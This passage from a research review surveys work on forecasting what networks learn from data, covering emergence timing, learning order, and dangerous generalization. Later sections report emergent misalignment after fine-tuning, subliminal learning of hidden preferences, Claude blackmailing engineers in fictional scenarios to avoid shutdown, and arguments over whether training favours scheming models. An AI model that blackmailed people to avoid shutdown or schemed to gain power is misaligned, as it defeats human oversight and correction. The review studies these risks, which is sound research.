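If the number of entities is fixed and the number of pairs seen grows in proportion to training steps, the transition should come after a number of steps proportional to √K. In runs with different numbers of properties, the accuracy curves for descriptions lined up once Lubana and colleagues divided the number of steps by √K. Accuracy in the main version reached 30 to 35 per cent, although memorizing the pairs seen in training would have given at most 20 per cent.

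The theory predicts how the transition moves as the number of properties, K, grows, but not the step at which it occurs, because it doesn't specify how many times a network must see a pair to learn it. Lubana and colleagues also checked the prediction by replotting runs they had already finished. The prediction failed for a related ability, unscrambling descriptive sentences. The point at which the network began to do this moved in proportion to K^1.5, so four times as many properties delayed it by a factor of eight instead of the predicted two. With twice as many entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2, and they have no explanation for either exponent.

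### The order in which networks learn

The order in which a model learns things may be easier to forecast than when it learns them. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, argue that networks learn simple statistics of their data, such as averages, before more complicated ones. They edited photographs from one class so that each pixel had the same distribution of values as in another class, but kept the original object recognizable. Between about 16 and 4,096 training steps, image classifiers tended to assign the edited photographs to the other class. The effect was strongest at around 512 steps and later disappeared.

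For text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer sequences. Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia models on random text that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens or pairs. The loss on this text fell early in training and then rose as the models came to rely on more complex patterns. It later fell again because the models had learned to infer the statistics from the preceding text.

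A partly heuristic argument suggests why models learn simple statistics of the data before complicated ones. The expected loss can be written as a sum in which each term multiplies one statistic by the loss's sensitivity to it. At the start of training, this sensitivity is very small for complicated statistics, so training has little effect on their terms until the model has learned the simpler statistics.

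Other experiments fit this picture. Aoyama and colleagues describe earlier work in which transformers trained on random Markov chains first predicted all symbols with equal probability, then matched the frequencies of single symbols in the sequence, and finally matched the frequencies of pairs. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on noisy data, and these also learned factored representations before some of them learned the more complicated dependence between factors.

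This suggests that a network trained on the even process should pause at a loss near 0.918 bits, when it has learned only how common each symbol is, then near 0.874 bits when it has learned to use one symbol of context, and near 0.792 bits when it has learned to use two. The forecast comes entirely from the source, and it would fail if the network learned the parity rule before those short-range patterns.

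Other models may be the most reliable guide to the order in which a large language model acquires skills. According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), skills emerged in a fairly consistent order in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, including models from different families trained on different data. Developers could use that order to check whether a new model is learning a skill earlier than expected. But if ordinary training corpora all lead to much the same order, measuring how the corpora differ would do little to improve predictions of it.

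### Tracking how attention heads specialize

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied which parts of a network respond to which kinds of data. The local learning coefficient measures a network's complexity by how precisely its parameters must be set to keep the loss low. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings that raise the loss by less than ε. Then

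λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], as ε approaches zero

Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and its loss is x². Halving ε makes the range of acceptable values √2 times narrower, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is x⁴, which is flatter near its minimum, λ = 1/4. A lower λ means more settings work equally well.

The refined version varies only one part of the network, such as an attention head, and can measure the loss on one kind of data. Wang and colleagues applied it throughout the training of a two-layer attention-only transformer. The heads' values followed similar curves at first, then diverged according to each head's function. Induction heads, which carry out a simple algorithm, ended with low values, while heads that memorized many common word sequences ended with high ones.

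Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher values on computer code because code often repeats names and syntax, and measurements confirmed this. Two induction heads had almost the same value on general text, but one had a much higher value on code. Disabling that head did the most harm to predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supports the interpretation that it had partly specialized in code.

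This links a property of the data to a particular part of the network, which a single number such as epiplexity can't do. But it isn't a forecast, because the coefficient has to be calculated from the network at each stage of training. The method also assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

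### When more compute favours a simpler rule

Measurements at low compute can also mislead us about what a network will learn at high compute. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes an experiment with rule 54, a cellular automaton whose patterns move and collide. Transformers received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 64 steps later.

Finzi and colleagues compared a direct model, which predicted only the final row, with a looped model, which also predicted intermediate rows. The most successful looped version predicted every fourth row, 16 in all. A cell depends on only nine cells from four steps earlier, but it can depend on the whole row from 64 steps earlier. The disadvantage is that this version has to produce 1,024 cells instead of 64, and Finzi and colleagues counted all of them towards its computing time and description length.

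Finzi and colleagues trained models of many sizes and, for each compute budget, selected the one that gave the shortest total description of the data. At low budgets, the best was a direct model. Its epiplexity rose with compute, probably because it was learning more of the moving patterns. Beyond a certain budget, the looped model gave a shorter description, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. They think the looped model had found the short exact rule and was applying it repeatedly. Looped models that predicted only two, four or eight rows never beat the direct model.

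A researcher who had measured epiplexity only below this threshold would have seen it rise steadily and predicted a model with an even larger collection of patterns. The best model above the threshold contained less information and probably used a different algorithm. The predicted and actual models would probably also generalize differently, because the exact rule works for any starting row, while a collection of patterns may fail on an unusual one. The direct models showed no sign of the change, so the researcher could have anticipated it only by tracking the looped models while they were still doing worse.

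The drop is a switch between two sets of separately trained models, not a change within one network during training. Finzi and colleagues also gave the looped models an advantage by providing the intermediate rows to learn from. They consider such cases uncommon and expect that for natural data, at realistic budgets, more compute will usually reveal more structure. But the experiment shows that extrapolating from small models isn't always safe, even when the process that generates the data is fully known.

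### Forecasts that start from the model

Other forecasting methods don't use data complexity. One predicts a larger model's loss from a scaling law, then estimates its ability from the relationship between loss and ability in existing models. Zucchet and colleagues note that measures of progress like these usually become available only after an ability has emerged in some model. They also describe a 2024 method by Charlie Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on a task and used the results to predict whether larger models could do it. This method avoids waiting for the ability to appear without fine-tuning, but someone has to choose the task first.

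The most carefully tested forecast of timing uses a signal from inside the network. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers on the same artificial language with different random seeds. The transformers learned to copy repeated sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. A forecast based on the data or the training settings would have been the same for all 30.

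Howe instead tracked the attention head that looks at the previous token, which forms earlier than the induction heads that depend on it. Its formation time predicted almost perfectly the order in which the runs acquired the ability (rank correlation 0.977), a median of 975 steps in advance. The training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps in advance.

Howe then set the forecasting rule before training new models. The ability appeared within the forecast interval in all ten runs of a slightly larger network and in nine of ten runs on a different language. Later experiments showed that the fixed interval would fail after some changes to the training settings. Halving the learning rate, for example, made the gap between the signal and the ability 2.3 times longer. A proportional rule worked better, because the signal usually appeared after about 84 per cent of the training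 that preceded the ability. The proportional rule, also set in advance, was right in all five runs of another test.

The data still mattered in two ways. In ten runs on the same language without repetition, the ability never appeared, as anyone could have forecast from the data alone. Howe also designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. The signal then gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the copying ability couldn't form. Combining it with early signs of copying in the network's behaviour removed the false alarms.

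None of these studies uses statistics of the training data to forecast a new ability in a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), and it isn't clear that anyone has published such a forecast. Howe's method isn't ready to make one because it requires a known early signal for each ability, and researchers don't have one for most of the abilities that concern them. It also needs many similar training runs for calibration, but developers usually train a frontier model only once.

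## Whether complexity measures can forecast dangerous generalization

More than one rule usually fits the training data, and one of them may be harmful in new situations. To forecast the harm, researchers have to predict which rule a network will learn. The clearest experiments on this question use English grammar, where neither rule is harmful.

### Sentences that fit two rules

To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. A network could learn to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence (the linear rule) or the auxiliary verb of the main clause (the hierarchical rule). Both rules work here, but only the hierarchical rule works on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The linear rule turns that sentence into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

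In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers on questions that fit both the hierarchical and the linear rule, then tested them on sentences where the rules give different results. A network scores 100 per cent on this test if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0 if it follows the linear rule.

Earlier researchers had mostly explained which rule a network learns by pointing to the network itself or its training. Some concluded that transformers generally follow the linear rule. Murty and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers can switch to the hierarchical rule if training continues long after they have mastered the training sentences.

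Qin and colleagues varied the data instead. Alongside the questions, they trained the network to copy statements. When every copied statement had a clause interrupting the main clause, like "who doesn't sing" above, most of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule for questions, but no run learned it when none of the statements had such a centre-embedded clause. Every run scored 100 per cent on new sentences of the same kind as the training questions, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

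The variety of the copied statements also affected what the networks learned. With fewer than five distinct sentence structures, the networks memorized those structures and learned no general rule. With 50 or more, they reliably settled on a general rule. In between, accuracy on the separating test rose and fell during training and differed between random seeds. Mixing the two kinds of statement also made training less stable, and the runs that did settle ended with accuracy close to either 100 or 0 per cent. For such data, a forecast could at best give the probability that a network learns each rule.

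Qin and colleagues define complexity as the share of centre-embedded sentences. This resembles a boundary in the Chomsky hierarchy, because unlimited centre-embedding requires a stack, while adding clauses at the end of a sentence does not. But the Chomsky level would be a poor predictor, because the same grammar can produce datasets from which networks learn different rules. Networks reliably learned the linear rule when 1 per cent of the statements were centre-embedded, and usually learned the hierarchical rule when 99 per cent were.

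### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small dataset) to write insecure computer code. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code showed almost no such effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security.

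*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sets three conditions for the effect. Fine-tuning must increase misaligned behaviour on prompts outside the training domain, the harmful content must also lie outside that domain, and the change must not be merely a loss of ability. A model fine-tuned on insecure code that answers a question about boredom with insecure code would fail the second condition.

Fine-tuning on bad advice also produces the effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice answered 168 prompts on other subjects eight times each. Misaligned answers made up 26.8 per cent of the total after medical training, 34.5 per cent after financial training and 27.3 per cent after sports training.

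How often emergent misalignment appears depends heavily on the model and the training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and its severity rose with model size (r = 0.67).

Even good data can cause some misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on user-rated chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones caused some too.

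*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on secure code raised a model's rate of unsafe responses from 40.8 to 47.9 per cent. Training on insecure code raised it slightly less, to 45.4 per cent. This differs from Betley's control result, perhaps because Wang's team used a different measure, the rate at which the model gave in to harmful requests. Further training of any kind can raise that rate by weakening the model's earlier safety training.

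### Is broad harm easier to learn than narrow harm?

Bad medical advice fits at least two rules, "give harmful advice about medicine" and "give harmful advice about everything". Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and co-authors argue that models learn the general rule because it is easier to reach and more stable. They use two measures to compare models that have learned each rule. Efficiency is how low the training loss gets for a parameter change of a given size, and stability is how little the loss rises when that change is perturbed.

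These measures are related to complexity because a small change that doesn't have to be exact takes fewer bits to describe. The local learning coefficient uses a similar idea. But Soligo and co-authors need to train models of both kinds before comparing them, so the comparison explains the outcome but doesn't forecast it. The result also depends on the starting model, because earlier training may already have made it easy to shift the model toward harmful advice.

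Other evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the data equally well but caused less broad harm. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they tested more questions. This suggests that training tends to produce the general rule, though they searched with only one model and one dataset.

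*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, by contrast, reports that models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of the task performance. If the general rule were easier in every sense, the misalignment would not appear later than the task performance. Perhaps models first learn the format and subject of the answers, and the general rule only helps reduce the loss that remains.

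### The relabelling argument

Measures of the data alone face a more basic problem, because they don't change when someone consistently swaps one symbol for another. Suppose a dataset contains many lines such as "bleach and ammonia: avoid" and "soap and water: mix". Swapping "avoid" and "mix" throughout turns sound advice into dangerous advice, but the measures defined at the start stay the same:

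- Every block of text has the same probability as its swapped version, so all the block entropies H(L) are unchanged. The entropy rate h and the excess entropy E depend only on these.
- Two pasts that gave the same probabilities for every future still do so after the swap. The causal states keep their probabilities, and the statistical complexity C is unchanged.
- Anyone can swap the two words in a grammar or an automaton without giving it more memory, so the Chomsky level is unchanged.

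Epiplexity, the length of the program that best compresses the data within a compute limit, hardly escapes. A theorem in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* implies that a reversible change can alter the total length of program and encoded data by little more than the length of the program that makes or undoes the change, provided that the time limit allows for running it. Naming two words in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 31 bits, which is negligible for a dataset of any size. (The split between program and encoded data could still shift if two programs were almost tied.)

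A network that starts with random parameters can't distinguish the two versions either, because it receives each token only as a number. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on such meaningless numbers, and the transformers learned the hidden factors in the data.

A complexity measure could still correlate with harm in one dataset, for example if the harmful examples were more repetitive than the rest, but it would fail on harmful text with ordinary statistics. The grammar experiments avoid this problem because whether a rule is hierarchical doesn't depend on what the words mean.

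### Complexity relative to a trained model

One reply to the relabelling argument is to measure complexity relative to a model that has already learned what words mean. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines conditional epiplexity this way. The compressing program can use the trained model, and only the program's own length counts toward the complexity. Swapping words in the new data but not in the model changes how well the model fits the data, so the argument no longer applies.

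Suppose a trained model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct answer on each of 1,000 yes-or-no safety questions. Encoding a dataset of correct answers then takes about 15 bits, with almost no additional program. Encoding a harmful dataset, in which every answer is wrong, takes about 6,640 bits with the same probabilities. But a program that reverses the model's answers might add only 50 bits and bring the encoding of the data back down to about 15 bits. The conditional epiplexity is therefore about 50 bits for the harmful dataset and close to zero for the correct one.

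This distinguishes the two datasets but doesn't measure harm. A third dataset could repeatedly state 1,000 harmless facts that are new to the model, each with an arbitrary yes-or-no answer. A program that stores the answers needs about 1,000 bits, so this dataset would score 20 times higher than the harmful one. A dataset that causes sudden, broad harm may even score low, because a model that has already learned what bad advice looks like needs little new information to start giving it.

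Conditional description length is more promising for comparing two rules that someone has already named. "Reverse the answer" is shorter than "reverse the answer if the question is about medicine", and both fit a dataset of bad medical advice equally well. Comparing their lengths would turn Soligo and co-authors' claim into a prediction from the starting model and the data. However, someone has to think of the harmful rule first, and nobody can directly calculate the shortest program that adds it to a large network. Estimating the length from a loss curve requires fine-tuning a model on the suspect data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* mentions applying the conditional measure to pretrained language models only as a possibility.

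### Predictors that read the content

Researchers have had more success with predictors that use a trained model to interpret the data. One example is persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and co-authors introduced in 2025. To find the vector for "evil", they record a model's activations under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be kind, then subtract the "kind" average from the "evil" average. Researchers can then measure how far the model's activations on a training dataset point in that direction.

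*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure that doesn't require a definition of evil. It is the distance between the original model's activations on a test prompt and its average activations on the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, test prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with only −0.07 before fine-tuning.

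The figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes noise, and reported the best layer for each model, although many other layers gave similar results. The measure also can't predict whether harm will appear, only where. Because it uses only the prompts from the training data, it would give the same distances if every harmful answer were replaced by a good one.

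Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. When they prompted four original models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, distance from the training data had no consistent relationship with harm. But in one of the four, the correlation was as strong as after fine-tuning (−0.66 and −0.65), so this evidence is not decisive. Their results on format are stronger. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut misalignment by about half on average, an effect that a predictor based only on the meaning of the data would miss.

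Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of forecasting in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception. For each combination of model, dataset and misbehaviour, a forecaster estimated the probability that fine-tuning would clearly increase the misbehaviour. The test used unseen datasets and the five most capable models.

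Their system gives a language model access to the dataset. The model rates how strongly the data pushes towards a given misbehaviour and towards misbehaviour in general. A simple regression combines these ratings with how often the given misbehaviour appeared in earlier experiments and how often the target model already shows it.

The table gives the chance that each forecaster ranks a random case where the misbehaviour appeared above a random case where it did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

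| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| The target model, asked about itself | 0.448 |
| Best language model, asked directly | 0.653 |
| Model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the system's four inputs | 0.785 |
| Full system | 0.801 |

The misbehaviour appeared in about 22 per cent of the test cases. Forecasting 22 per cent every time would give a mean squared error of about 0.17. The system's error was 0.134, a moderate improvement. The rating for misbehaviour in general contributed most, and it correlated strongly (0.79) with the number of kinds of misbehaviour that appeared after training. This result fits the idea of a broad change in character better than it fits Li and colleagues' argument.

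Chen and colleagues came close to forecasting misbehaviour in advance, but only for models fine-tuned on datasets of 1,000 examples, and they measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. They also used their system to remove suspect examples from an ordinary chat dataset. Models trained on the filtered data usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in open-ended conversations.

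### Subliminal learning

A predictor that relies on the content of training data can work only if that content contains signs of what a model will learn from it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case without such signs, which they named subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

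The effect normally requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Training on the same numbers can therefore pass the preference to one student but not to another, so no measure of the numbers alone can account for both outcomes.

The training method also matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits its complexity. In one experiment, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, the rate was 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 22.0 per cent at rank 256.

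The student also had to see the same standing instructions in training and testing. Without them, the rate at rank 32 fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, which makes it less dangerous in practice but no easier to forecast from the data.

Wang and colleagues tried to predict such effects by passing the data through the student before any training. They averaged the original model's activations over the dataset, added a multiple of this average to its activations on test questions, and recorded how its answers changed. Their training texts seemed unrelated to the preferences they conveyed, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in them. These are the results for one model, as the percentage of answers that name each item:

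| Item | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method got the direction right in three of the four cases but badly underestimated the change for Reagan. Wang and colleagues also tried several multiples and reported the best result as the prediction. In a real forecast, they would have had to choose the multiple beforehand.

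### Teaching reasons instead of actions

Developers also want to forecast which data will make a model behave well in new situations. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had found that Claude sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several datasets for preventing this and similar behaviour:

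| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None of these datasets | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasons, larger dataset | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data was much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. Training on it still worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times larger, and it also led to better behaviour in a separate, broader set of tests. Training on scenarios like the test, by contrast, can hide a problem without fixing it.

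The quality of the answers mattered more than the choice of situations. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to match Anthropic's written principles, the misalignment rate rose to 19 per cent. Neither the number of tokens nor similarity to the test would have predicted these results. The researchers think the data works because the meaning of the answers teaches ethical reasoning. They did not measure the complexity of the datasets, so the better ones may also have contained more learnable structure.

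### Does simplicity favour scheming?

The most worrying form of dangerous generalization is scheming, in which a model behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Some researchers argue that training might produce schemers if it favours simple goals. They reason that many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme, so the simplest of them is probably simpler than the goal its developers intended.

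According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down what a network does. Hubinger assumes a model's complexity is the sum of the complexity of its knowledge of the world, its method of pursuing goals, and the goal itself, which is the only part that differs between a schemer and an honest model.

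Carlsmith doubts that the difference in complexity is large. Any capable model needs concepts such as honesty, including a schemer, which needs them to deceive its trainers. The only extra complexity comes from pointing to one of these concepts as the goal. If a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits would be enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer would need at most about 50 fewer parameters, out of perhaps a trillion. It might also have to do extra work to decide when to cooperate and when to defect.

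An advantage of 50 bits is negligible as a share of a network's capacity, but if each extra bit halves the odds that training picks a solution, as some theories of simplicity bias suggest, it would make the simpler goal about 10¹⁵ times more likely. The argument therefore depends on how strongly training favours short descriptions, and on which kind of short description it favours.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute the related argument that training will probably produce schemers because there are more possible schemers than honest models. The same reasoning would imply that networks always memorize their training data. For example, almost none of the functions that fit 992 four-digit addition problems give correct answers to the remaining problems, yet trained networks do generalize. This is a strong objection to counting possible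 models, but it doesn't refute the simplicity argument, since a preference for simple functions is one explanation of why networks generalize.

They object that the simplicity argument uses "simpler" ambiguously, and that the argument is circular if the word just means "more likely to result from training". They also deny that networks store a goal separately from the rest of their behaviour, an assumption Hubinger's sum requires. Finally, they cite evidence that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could succeed.

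An experiment like the one on grammar could test whether training favours short descriptions strongly enough for the argument to hold. Researchers would train many copies of a pretrained model on data that fits two harmless goals equally well, and vary how many extra bits one goal requires given what the model has already learned. If the preference is that strong, each extra bit should roughly halve the odds that a copy learns that goal. Researchers would first need a way to measure how many bits a single goal takes up inside a network, because the estimators for epiplexity give only a total for a whole training run.
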